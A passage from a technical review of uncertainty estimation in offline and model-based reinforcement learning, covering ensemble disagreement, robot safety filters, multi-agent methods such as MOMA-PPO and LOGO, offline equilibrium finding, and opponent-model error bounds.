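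To see what this does to disagreement, write $c$ for the content of the frames, $m$ for the block's motion and $a$ for the action. If no member of the ensemble uses $m$, each prediction has the form

$$f_i(c,m,a)=g_i(c,a),$$

and the disagreement between two members is

$$\left\|g_i(c,a)-g_j(c,a)\right\|,$$

which doesn't depend on $m$. Suppose the block is at position 200 with nothing touching it, and the three members predict that it will next be at 199, 200 and 201. They make the same predictions whether the block is at rest or sliding at 20 pixels per step. The largest gap between them is 2 in both cases, while the residual of their average rises from 0 to 20.

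The identifiability argument is that a change in friction shows up only in how the block responds, so if the predictions don't depend on that response, no statistic computed from them can reveal the change. Adding ensemble members with different starting weights changes the functions $g_i$ but doesn't make them depend on $m$, so Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. The argument is convincing for more members of the same kind, but members with other encoders might use the motion. The paper lists testing them as future work.

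The argument explains why disagreement didn't rise, but not why it fell. Disagreement may have fallen because a sliding block is often out of the pusher's reach, though the paper doesn't test this. An untouched block always stays where it is in the training data, so the members would agree on this easy case.

Khan and Šiljak think training with several levels of friction would probably fix this failure. But the same problem would remain for anything else that stayed constant in the data. They suggest using predictors that infer the current dynamics from recent movement, as some controllers for legged robots already do.

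### How far the result extends

The three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the original model, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as large. Weak training affects the absolute level of disagreement, and therefore the alarm rates, more than it affects the paired ratios. The frame-replacement results also held for the original predictor, but disagreement can't be measured with a single predictor, so a fully trained ensemble remains untested. The experiments also cover only one task, one architecture and a deterministic simulator.

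Khan and Šiljak say they aren't claiming that MOReL or MOPO fails, since both work with short lists of state variables. The slippery floor also tests detection of rule shift, which those methods don't need because they guard against input shift in one fixed environment. The weak ranking over long rollouts is more relevant to them, if it carries over to their models.

The paper also calls ensemble disagreement the only uncertainty estimate that one can add to these frozen models, but Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) add another in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*. They train a separate network on a frozen model's rollouts to map the probable future positions of each point on an object. In a block-lifting task, the network's probabilities matched the observed success rates across 5,117 attempts. A planner that used the maps succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, against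 59.8% for one that used a single predicted position per point. These probabilities are available before the robot acts, but they describe outcomes under the training physics, so there is little reason to expect them to hold on a slippery floor.

### Conflicting evidence from other latent models

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, judges disagreement more favourably. For five predictors on a frozen encoder of the same type, the rank correlation between disagreement and future feature error was 0.68 on data from a task policy but only 0.03 on data from random actions. In two other kinds of world model, it was 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly worsened the ranking in both, and Vakalis recommends disagreement alone as the default signal.

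The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Vakalis left the physics unchanged and measured this error in features. Khan and Šiljak also found that disagreement ranks feature error far better than physical error. Another of Vakalis's experiments shows how much the two kinds of error can differ. In a model of a running cheetah, the predicted effect of an action on the features as a whole pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part that determined the body's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

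The conflict with *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) is more direct. Berger and colleagues studied recurrent world models, which carry a memory from step to step, on four simulated control tasks. In 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in body positions kept accumulating. They attribute this to an attractor, meaning that imagined rollouts tend to drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, whatever the real robot would be doing. Those states often come from successful behaviour, which may be why the models also predicted too much reward.

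Some of the fall in disagreement is expected, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement. But disagreement also stayed low and flat in rollouts from familiar states while the error grew. In Khan and Šiljak's rollouts, disagreement rose steadily over 50 steps. The different architectures may explain this contrast. The ensemble in *Biased Dreams* also scores only the next transition from the current imagined state, so a rollout that has reached a familiar but wrong state gets a low score. Both papers nevertheless find that disagreement is a poor measure of accumulated physical error.

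### Safety filters and observed error

These findings matter for latent safety filters, which check each action a robot's policy proposes. The filter learns a value $V(z)$, the worst safety margin the robot will encounter from latent state $z$ if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. If the value of the next state predicted by the world model falls below a small threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with one from a fallback policy.

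*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds disagreement to this design. Its filter, UNISafe, treats a state as a failure if disagreement there is too high. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, 41% of episodes failed without a filter, 30% with a filter that didn't use disagreement, and 20% with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues assume no unknown disturbances occur during operation, which excludes a floor that turns slippery.

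Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe without that protection. A simulated car drove onto a patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, whereas the residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. Their own filter uses the residual, $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$, to set a radius $q$ around the next predicted state $\hat z$, and then judges the action by the least safe state within it:

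$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le \min(q,\,q_{\max})}V(z).$$

A method called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. At each step, $q$ is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past residuals, and

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest residual exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

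Unlike an ordinary conformal threshold, this long-run rate doesn't require exchangeable data. Adding the cap $q_{\max}$, which keeps the search close to realistic states, makes exchangeability necessary again. With the settings from the hardware experiments, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that prediction residuals exceed the radius on at most a fraction $0.45+17/T$ of $T$ steps. This limit is loose and doesn't bound the accident rate.

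The hardware experiments consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival. When the arm jerked suddenly, UNISafe also rescued many throws, which fits Khan and Šiljak's account because the jerk is an unfamiliar action that enters the model's input. Their account fits a simulated arm task less well, because UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter with delayed images or a changed time step, although it often left the robot stalled. Disagreement can therefore respond to some mismatches between model and world, perhaps once they have led the robot into unfamiliar states.

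The residual is delayed, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* that it also mixes the effect of a fault with the model's ordinary error. It can even fall when a fault occurs. A weakened motor, for example, moves the robot less, which can make the next frame easier to predict.

ACTUS keeps only the part of the residual that a rotation or rescaling of the robot's commands could have caused. In tests with the DINO-WM model on Push-T and a robot-arm task, it pooled 50 episodes at a time and raised an alarm for all 113 faults and for none of the held-out normal groups. It then corrected the commands, which raised the success rate on the main set of Push-T faults from 54% to 72%. A slippery floor doesn't rotate or rescale the commands, so its effect would show up mainly in the rest of the residual.

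## MOMA-PPO: unfamiliar combinations of actions in offline team learning

Suppose two robots carry a table around a pillar. In some recordings both pass it on the left, and in others both pass it on the right. If one goes left and the other goes right, the table hits the pillar. The recordings contain each of these actions but never this combination, so checking each robot's action separately would not reveal the problem. A dynamics model can detect it only if its input is the joint action.

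The number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. Five agents with ten actions each have $10^5=100{,}000$ joint actions in every state. If 10,000 samples from one state are spread evenly, every agent takes each of its actions about 1,000 times, but the samples cover at most a tenth of the joint actions.

### How familiar actions combine into unfamiliar ones

Learning can steer a team towards action combinations missing from the dataset. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which two agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The dataset contains (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), but not (B, B). In each agent's own records, B always earned 1 and A earned 0.5 on average. Both agents therefore switch to B, and the team plays (B, B), which earns 0.

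Many team methods split the value of a joint action into one part per agent. In the simplest version, the value is the sum of the parts, $Q(a_1,a_2)=Q_1(a_1)+Q_2(a_2)$. This form fits all three recorded rewards exactly and predicts $1+1-0=2$ for (B, B). Every member of an ensemble with this form would make the same prediction, so disagreement would be zero at the only unfamiliar pair. Disagreement can therefore reveal a new combination only if the models can represent interactions between the agents' actions.

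Copying good data doesn't solve the problem either. If the dataset contains only the two winning pairs, each agent's recorded actions are half A and half B. Two agents that independently imitate their own recorded actions will choose the same action, and earn nothing, half the time. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024) avoids the problem in the first dataset by updating the agents one after another. Once agent 1 has switched to B, agent 2 does best by staying with A.

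*Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) estimates the value of a next state by replacing the recorded actions of only $k$ agents with actions from the new policies and keeping the rest. If the agents acted independently when the data were collected, the resulting shift in the joint action distribution grows only linearly with $k$. For example, if each of five agents' new policies differs from the one that produced its recorded actions by a total variation distance of 0.05, replacing one agent's actions shifts the joint distribution by 0.05, and replacing all five agents' actions shifts it by at most 0.25.

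On random data from a navigation task, replacing one agent's action at a time scored higher than a rival method with full joint updates (77.7 against 62.2). It scored lower on expert data (97.2 against 112), where changing one agent's action can disrupt the team's tight coordination. Jin and Montana's main method therefore mixes all values of $k$, with weights inversely proportional to the disagreement $u_k$ in an ensemble of value functions. If $u_1=0.1$ and $u_2=0.4$, the weights for a team of two are 0.8 and 0.2.

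### Letting the team practise inside a model

*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) divides coordination into two problems. Strategy agreement means choosing the same strategy when several are equally good, such as going left or right around the pillar. Strategy fine-tuning means adjusting to what teammates do, such as walking at their pace. Agents that learn online solve both by trial and error, because a change in one agent's behaviour soon affects what the others experience. A fixed dataset shows only how the policies that produced it worked together.

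Their method, MOMA-PPO, restores the trial and error by letting the agents interact in a learned model. It trains the team centrally, using all the agents' information, but each agent later acts only on its own observations. The model is an ensemble that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends from the global state and the joint action. Barde and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five that predict held-out data best, as MOPO does.

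They compute two measures of disagreement. The first is the variance of the $N$ predicted rewards $\hat r_m$ around their mean $\bar r$:

$$\epsilon_r=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(\hat r_m-\bar r)^2.$$

The second joins the next state and the reward into one vector $x$ and measures the size of the ensemble's covariance matrix:

$$\epsilon_g=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2},\qquad C_{ij}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(\hat x_{i,m}-\bar x_i)(\hat x_{j,m}-\bar x_j).$$

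The paper's formula swaps the two means, presumably by mistake. The matrix also shows whether errors in different components are correlated. With two components of variance $v$ each, $\epsilon_g$ is about $1.4v$ if the members' deviations are uncorrelated and $2v$ if they are perfectly correlated. Because the measure squares differences, the 35-fold rise in disagreement in the pushed-object example would become nearly 1,200-fold.

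In each rollout, all the agents sample actions from their current policies and receive the penalised reward

$$\tilde r=\bar r-\lambda_r\epsilon_r-\lambda_g\epsilon_g.$$

The rollout ends after $k$ steps, or earlier if $\epsilon_g$ reaches a threshold. A multi-agent version of PPO then updates the policies, and the next batch of rollouts shows how the updated policies work together.

MOMA-PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, as MOPO does, but it penalises disagreement, whereas MOPO's code penalises predicted standard deviation. Its early stop resembles MOReL's but carries no extra punishment, and NEUBAY later used a similar stop. MOMA-PPO also clips every predicted state to the range of values in the dataset. Without clipping, predictions exploded within a few steps. Clipping treats each component separately, so it doesn't exclude unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

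### Results in a coordination game and on simulated robots

Barde and colleagues first tested strategy agreement in a game where two agents earn a reward of 1 for choosing the same direction and 0 otherwise. In the "favourable" dataset, both went right 75% of the time. In the "neutral" dataset, both chose at random. In the "unfavourable" dataset, the first agent usually went left and the second usually went right.

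MOMA-PPO scored a perfect 1 on all three datasets, as did IQL, a model-free method, when a single controller chose both agents' actions. Agents trained to imitate their own recorded actions scored 1, 0.55 and 0. MAIQL, a version of IQL for teams, coordinated on the first two datasets but scored 0 on the unfavourable one, where its conservatism kept each agent close to its recorded behaviour. All three datasets contain all four joint actions, so the game tests whether agents can agree on a strategy, not how they handle missing combinations.

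The Reacher task, which uses a two-jointed arm, is closer to the pillar example. A separate agent controls each joint, and the dataset mixes expert teams that bend the arm clockwise with expert teams that bend it counter-clockwise. On a scale where the reference expert scores 1, MOMA-PPO scored 1.07 when both agents saw everything, the same as IQL with a single controller. When only one agent could see the target, MOMA-PPO scored 1.00, compared with 0.84 for cloning and 0.80 for MAIQL.

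The last task splits a four-legged robot, Ant, among four agents, with one leg each. In the version with limited observations, only one agent senses the body's direction and speed, so it has to steer the whole robot. The table also shows what happened when Barde and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator:

| Ant dataset | Best model-free method | MOMA-PPO | MOMA-PPO, true simulator |
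| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full observations, random | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| Full observations, medium | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Full observations, full-replay | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| Full observations, expert | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| Limited observations, random | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Limited observations, medium | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Limited observations, full-replay | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
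| Limited observations, expert | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

MOMA-PPO did best on all eight datasets, though with only three random seeds per dataset. With limited observations, its lead was large on medium and full-replay data and negligible on expert data. Barde and colleagues attribute the weak result on expert data to narrow coverage, which leaves the model unable to simulate varied behaviour. On medium data, MOMA-PPO's agents scored 0.54, well below the recorded average of 0.80, which came from a controller that could sense the whole robot.

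### Separating practice from caution

MOMA-PPO improved on every dataset when it was trained in the true simulator, which has no ensemble disagreement to penalise. Its advantage over model-free methods therefore seems to come mainly from the simulated interaction, while the uncertainty estimate reduces the harm when the simulation is wrong. Barde and colleagues don't investigate why MOMA-PPO avoided the edge-of-reach problem that MOBILE had with the true model. Changing the maximum rollout length from 5 to 50 steps made little difference to MOMA-PPO.

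Interaction alone isn't enough, however. When the researchers let MAIQL continue learning on rollouts from the true simulator, it remained far behind, scoring −0.07 on full-replay data with limited observations. They suspect that an algorithm designed for a fixed dataset becomes unstable when the data change along with the policies.

With the learned model, removing either the penalty on $\epsilon_g$ or the early stop made the results unsatisfactory. Removing the penalty on $\epsilon_r$ did no harm, since $\epsilon_g$ already includes the reward. MOPO's penalty on predicted standard deviation did significantly worse than the disagreement penalty in three of four comparisons on full-replay data. In the fourth, with full observations and the early stop in place, the difference was not significant.

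None of these tests shows that disagreement rises specifically when familiar actions form an unfamiliar combination. In the Ant data, one controller moved all four legs, so new policies could differ from the data in individual actions as well as in their combinations. This could be tested directly with the Reacher data by pairing a clockwise agent with a counter-clockwise one and comparing disagreement with the model's error, but Barde and colleagues report only the teams' scores.

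### Building the global state from local predictions

A model of the whole team has to learn from inputs that grow with every added agent. In *Puzzle it Out*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the prediction into two steps. Their world model, LOGO, first predicts each agent's next observation from that agent's current observation and action and the global state. A second network then combines these predictions into the next global state $s'$ and the reward.

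LOGO has no ensemble of full models. An extra network predicts the next global state directly, as $\hat s$, and the uncertainty is the distance between the two answers:

$$u=\|\hat s-s'\|.$$

This is in effect the disagreement between two differently built models. LOGO doesn't subtract it from the reward, because an additional penalty would make things worse wherever the model already underestimates the reward. It changes how often the learner trains on each simulated transition instead, using weights proportional to

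$$w\propto\exp\left(\mathrm{clip}(C-u,\,0,\,C)\right).$$

With $C=2$, a transition with $u=0.2$ is 2.7 times as likely to enter a training batch as one with $u=1.2$. Above $u=2$ the weight stops falling, so even a highly uncertain transition appears about a sixth as often as the one with $u=0.2$. Reweighting also leaves the predicted reward unchanged. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 3, the learner still trains on that 3, less often but with no penalty for uncertainty. Much of the protection against such errors must come from the underlying learner, a multi-agent version of CQL that lowers the values of unrecorded actions and also imitates the data.

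In a comparison on medium data, reweighting beat a reward penalty on all three robots:

| Robot | Reweighting | Reward penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1302 ± 189 | 1133 ± 166 |
| Ant | 1436 ± 6 | 1245 ± 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2805 ± 56 | 2539 ± 74 |

The confidence intervals overlap for Hopper but not for the other two. LOGO was tested in 20 settings in the combat game StarCraft and 12 on simulated robots. It had the highest average in 28 of the 32, although many of its leads in StarCraft were within the margin of error. The baselines did not include MOMA-PPO, but they did include a version of MOReL, which scored 8.8 on one set of expert StarCraft data where LOGO scored 18.5. LOGO also ran four to five times as fast as an ensemble.

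As the formulas are written, each local prediction omits the teammates' current actions. In the game where agents must choose differently, whenever agent 1 chose B in the data, its teammate chose A, so agent 1's local model would learn what follows from that pair. The same is true for agent 2. At the unrecorded pair (B, B), both local models would receive familiar inputs, so a large gap between the two paths isn't guaranteed. LOGO's higher average accuracy doesn't show whether it can detect such a case.

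### Scoring the whole model before using it

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, consider datasets that lack the global state. A recurrent network compresses the team's past observations and actions into a latent state. The method uses the best five models from an ensemble of seven to approximate a probability distribution over possible worlds.

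They assess this ensemble by its multi-agent posterior information loss (MPIL), the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted outcome distributions over the states and joint actions in the data. The true distribution is unknown, but MPIL equals the model's prediction loss minus a constant, the randomness of the environment. Changes in loss on held-out data therefore equal changes in MPIL. The program adds training data in stages and stops when MPIL levels off.

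MPIL, written $I$ below, also limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

$$\text{shortfall}\le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{C\,I}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the full range of possible returns, and $C$ is the largest factor by which either policy visits any pair of state and joint action more often than the dataset does. This $C$ is unrelated to LOGO's $C$. If a policy uses a joint action that is not in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

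Large teams make $C$ very large even when the data has full coverage. Suppose five agents choose uniformly among ten actions in the data, and the new policy always takes one particular joint action. If the new policy visits each state as often as the data does, $C$ is 100,000. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is then informative only if $I$ is below about $3\times10^{-8}$. MPIL also averages only over recorded pairs, so a model can score very well while being wrong about every missing pair, and MPIL can't flag a particular unfamiliar joint action.

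During policy training, the method samples a model from the ensemble for each imagined trajectory and does not penalise disagreement between models. The listed settings still keep the policy near the data, because they use one-step rollouts and a heavy conservative term in the learner. On multi-agent versions of twelve D4RL datasets, the method had the best score in eight. Its average score was 36.5, against 25.8 for MOMA-PPO and 25.5 for behaviour cloning.

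MOMA-PPO scored below cloning on six of the twelve datasets here, though it had beaten cloning throughout the original Reacher and Ant experiments. Hiding the global state doesn't easily explain the drop, because the agents' local observations together still contain the full D4RL observation, and MOMA-PPO can use them combined as its state. Different tasks, settings or implementations may be responsible. MOMA-PPO's advantage over cloning is therefore less reliable than its original results suggest.

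### Why an equilibrium needs records of moves nobody should make

Teammates share a reward, but players in a game may have different interests. The usual goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategies, and it is zero at an equilibrium. Confirming an equilibrium requires knowing what would happen if a player switched.

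Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show the difficulty with two small games. The first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one. The payoffs are the same in both games except in one cell, and the dataset contains every pair except that one:

| | Second player: $b_1$ | Second player: $b_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player: $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
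| First player: $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, because switching to $a_2$ would reduce the first player's payoff to 0. In game 2 the same switch would raise it to 1, so $(a_1,b_1)$ is no longer stable and the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. The dataset includes the equilibrium pair of each game, but we can't tell from it which game we are in. Whatever strategies an algorithm chooses, the two players' possible gains from switching total at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, and more data of the same kind won't change this.

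A single agent can learn from data that cover only the best policy. For two players with opposed interests, Cui and Du prove that the data must also cover every case in which one player deviates from the equilibrium while the other follows it. They call this condition unilateral concentration and show that it is necessary and sufficient. With five players, ten actions each and an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, it requires $1+5\times9=46$ joint actions, whereas full coverage requires 100,000. However, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover it.

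### Searching for equilibria with a range of predicted payoffs

Real datasets will rarely meet this condition. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) therefore look for strategies that are likely to have low regret given the available data. They start from policy space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing list of strategies. PSRO simulates the listed strategies against each other to fill a payoff table, chooses a mixture of them, trains a new strategy to do well against this mixture, and adds it to the list.

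Their offline version, COffeE-PSRO, replaces the game with four learned dynamics models. Its uncertainty measure is the largest gap between any two models' predicted rewards $R_i$, summed over the players $i$:

$$\rho(s,a)=\max_{j,k}\sum_i\left|R_i^{j}(s,a)-R_i^{k}(s,a)\right|.$$

A new strategy usually trains on the average predicted reward minus $\lambda\rho$, much as in MOPO. In a fraction $\alpha$ of training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the strategy is trained only to keep $\rho$ low. This favours strategies for which the models can predict the results of many replies, including ones a sensible opponent would not choose.

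R2D, the program for choosing the mixture, uses the lowest of the four predicted payoffs for staying with a strategy and the highest for leaving it. A pessimistic single agent assumes that an unfamiliar action will turn out badly, but a cautious search for an equilibrium has to allow for the possibility that an unfamiliar deviation might turn out well for the player who tries it. Suppose the models predict 4.5 to 5.5 for staying with strategy X and 3 to 7 for the best alternative. Both midpoints are 5, so X looks like an equilibrium if only midpoints are used, but its worst-case regret is $7-4.5=2.5$. If strategy Y has a range of 4.6 to 5.0 for staying and 4.5 to 5.2 for leaving, its regret is 0.05 at the midpoints and only 0.6 in the worst case, so R2D's criterion favours Y.

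This protection still depends on the models disagreeing. In Cui and Du's games, models that only add one effect per player would all predict $0.25+0.75-0.5=0.5$ for the missing cell, $(a_2,b_1)$. Their predictions would all make this pair the equilibrium, which is wrong in both games.

Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, and neither knows how much the other values them. The datasets came either from random play or from a mixture of five equilibria that PSRO had found in the true game. *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, the 2022 method behind the two baselines, also runs PSRO inside a learned model but without uncertainty penalties, and one variant blends the result with a cloned policy. The entries are the players' total regret in the true game, so lower is better, and all three methods use R2D for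 the final choice of mixture:

| Recorded games | COffeE-PSRO | No penalty | No penalty, plus cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500, equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 500, random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000, equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 1,000, random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000, equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |
| 2,000, random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |

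COffeE-PSRO had the lowest regret in four of the six settings, and its advantage over the version without a penalty was clearest on random play. With only 500 random games, cloning did slightly better, perhaps because the models had too little data to show where caution was needed. Cloning did worst on all three sets of equilibrium play, for the same reason it fails at strategy agreement. If some recorded pairs follow one equilibrium and others follow another, cloning blends the two, and the blend need not be an equilibrium.

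Predicted payoffs had larger errors when $\rho$ was larger, so the range is a useful signal in this game. But the settings with the most accurate payoff tables did not give the lowest regret. With $\alpha=0.2$ and 1,000 random games, regret was 2.26 at $\lambda=2$, 2.12 at $\lambda=4$ and 3.75 at $\lambda=6$. The heaviest penalty kept the search among strategies whose payoffs the models could predict well, and the search missed better ones. Nguyen and Wellman found the best setting by measuring regret in the true game, so this tuning wasn't truly offline either.

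## Carrying the error penalty over to a model of the other agents

MOMA-PPO trains a whole team, so its training program chooses every agent's action and only has to learn what follows from them. A self-driving car's program doesn't control the other drivers, so to simulate the next second of traffic it has to predict their actions as well as how the cars will then move. Predicting their actions requires an action-prediction model, a learned function that maps what the observer can see to another agent's action. Errors in this model can mislead a policy just as dynamics errors do, and MOPO's penalty extends to them with little change.

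### Adding the error of the action model

With one other agent, the learner's effective dynamics $P_1$ are the true dynamics $P$ averaged over that agent's policy $\pi_2$. The learned version, $\hat P_1$, uses an action model $\hat\pi_2$ and a dynamics model $\hat P$ instead. The difference between the two splits into two sums over the other agent's action $a_2$:

$$\hat P_1-P_1=\sum_{a_2}(\hat\pi_2-\pi_2)\,P+\sum_{a_2}\hat\pi_2\,(\hat P-P).$$

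The first sum has the right physics and the wrong action probabilities, and the second has the wrong physics. By the triangle inequality, with $d$ as MOPO's distance from 0 to 2,

$$d(\hat P_1,P_1)\le d(\hat\pi_2,\pi_2)+\mathbb{E}_{a_2\sim\hat\pi_2}\left[d(\hat P,P)\right].$$

The MOPO paper considers a single agent, but its telescoping argument applies directly when $P_1$ replaces $P$. The penalty is then $\lambda$ times the sum of the dynamics error and the action error. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 9. If the two errors are 0.02 and 0.10, the penalty is $9\times0.12=1.08$, so even a step with the maximum reward has a penalized reward of $-0.08$.

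If several other agents act independently given the state, the error in their joint action is at most the sum of their individual errors. With three such agents the penalty is $9\times(0.02+0.30)=2.88$. A policy that incurred this penalty at every step would have a penalised return of at most −18.8, well below the worst possible real return of −10. These figures also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the learner's own action. If it depends on the others' actions too, a wrong prediction also distorts the reward at that step, which raises the two penalties to 1.18 and 3.18.

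Modeling the agents independently can hide errors in the prediction of their joint action. Suppose the learner has to stay out of the way of the two table-carrying robots, which pass the pillar on each side half the time. A separate action model for each robot can be perfect, giving each side a probability of 0.5, but multiplying the two models' probabilities gives a 50% chance that the robots split up, which they never do. The individual errors are zero, but the error in the joint action is 1, which requires a penalty of 9.

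Only differences in the penalty between states affect the policy, so a large penalty isn't necessarily a problem. If the action model were equally wrong everywhere and all episodes had the same length, the penalty would lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged. The penalty helps when the learner can choose between situations where the other agents are predictable and ones where they aren't.

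The other agents don't need a separate model. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* that a learner with only recorded data can treat the other agent's behaviour as part of the environment's dynamics, which turns the problem into ordinary offline learning. In *UMBRELLA*, Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021) use one such model for a whole traffic scene. It predicts several distinct futures for each plan to account for the randomness in other drivers' behaviour, which they say earlier methods often neglected. A single model avoids adding up two worst cases and doesn't need a record of the other agents' actions. With separate models, the physics model stays valid when a driver's habits change, so only the action model needs retraining.

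### Opponent-wise rollouts

*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents AORPO, the main published method that uses separate errors for separate agents. The paper uses "opponent" for every other agent, including teammates. AORPO learns online and assumes that the learner can send any state, real or imagined, to another agent and receive the action that agent would take. It aims to learn with few of these queries as well as few steps in the environment.

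Their theorem covers rollouts of $k$ steps that start from recorded states. It bounds the difference between a policy's real return and its return in these rollouts by

$$2r_{\max}\left[k\,\epsilon_m+(k+1)\sum_j\epsilon_j+\frac{(2-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\delta_i+\sum_j\delta_j\Big)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the dynamics error, $\epsilon_j$ is the error of the model of opponent $j$, and each $\delta$ is how far an agent's policy has moved since the data were collected. All are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1. The action errors count $k+1$ times because a wrong action also changes the reward at its own step. The proof treats the error in the opponents' joint action as equal to the sum of the individual errors. That sum is actually an upper bound on the joint error, but the final bound still holds.

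On this scale, the errors in the example above become 0.01 and 0.05. With five-step rollouts, the two model-error terms come to 0.70 for one opponent and 1.90 for three. The proof scales returns to lie between −1 and 1, so any two returns differ by at most 2, and the bound for three opponents is almost uninformative. As with MOReL and MOPO, the theorem is more useful as a guide to design than as a numerical guarantee.

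Zhang and colleagues draw the lesson that an inaccurate opponent model should take part in fewer steps. The program uses the model of opponent $j$ for the first

$$n_j=\left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_{j'}\epsilon_{j'}}{\epsilon_j}\right\rfloor$$

steps of a rollout and queries the real agent for the rest. With $k=10$ and errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the three models run for 10, 5 and 2 steps. Each then contributes $n_j\epsilon_j=1$ to the accumulated error, for a total of 3. Using all three models throughout would give 8. The rollout needs 13 queries, compared with 30 if the learner always asked the real agents.

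The rule compares opponent models only with each other, so the most accurate one always runs for all $k$ steps, even if its predictions are poor. With a single opponent, the rule never triggers a query. AORPO therefore has no counterpart to MOReL's threshold or MOPO's penalty, which depend on the absolute size of the uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of eight to ten dynamics models, but only uses it to pick one at random for each step. It trains just one model per opponent, so it can't measure disagreement about that opponent's actions.

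The error estimate for discrete actions also treats an agent's randomness as model error. The program samples an action from the model and counts how often it differs from the real one on recent held-out data. If an agent picks uniformly among five actions, even a perfect model's samples will differ from the real actions 80% of the time. If another agent is deterministic and its model is wrong 20% of the time, the rule gives the flawed model ten steps and the perfect one only two.

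The experiments used small simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. On two cooperative tasks, AORPO matched the final performance of model-free methods with fewer steps in the environment. On a third, where the agents had different kinds of actions and were harder to predict, it needed fewer interactions between agents. For the competitive tasks, the following scores are the agent's reward minus its adversary's. MASAC is the model-free algorithm on which AORPO builds:

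| Task | Adversary's method | MASAC agent | AORPO agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-away | MASAC | −6.68 | −6.28 |
| Keep-away | AORPO | −8.31 | −7.65 |
| Physical deception | MASAC | 19.64 | 32.49 |
| Physical deception | AORPO | 16.36 | 20.89 |
| Predator–prey | MASAC | −74.93 | −25.69 |
| Predator–prey | AORPO | −47.79 | −45.70 |

AORPO did better in all six comparisons, though by very different margins. These results provide little evidence about the adaptive rule, because agents in the competitive tasks could query only their teammates and always used models to predict their rivals. In keep-away and predator–prey, the scored agent has no teammates, so its advantage must come from the learned models.

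A more direct test used a navigation task with three cooperating agents. Using opponent models for the whole rollout accumulated more error than the adaptive rule did, and came with a loss of performance that the rule avoided. The rule also matched the performance of querying the real agents every time, with fewer interactions. This is reasonable evidence that it helps to rely on each model according to its accuracy, at least in a simple task where queries are possible.

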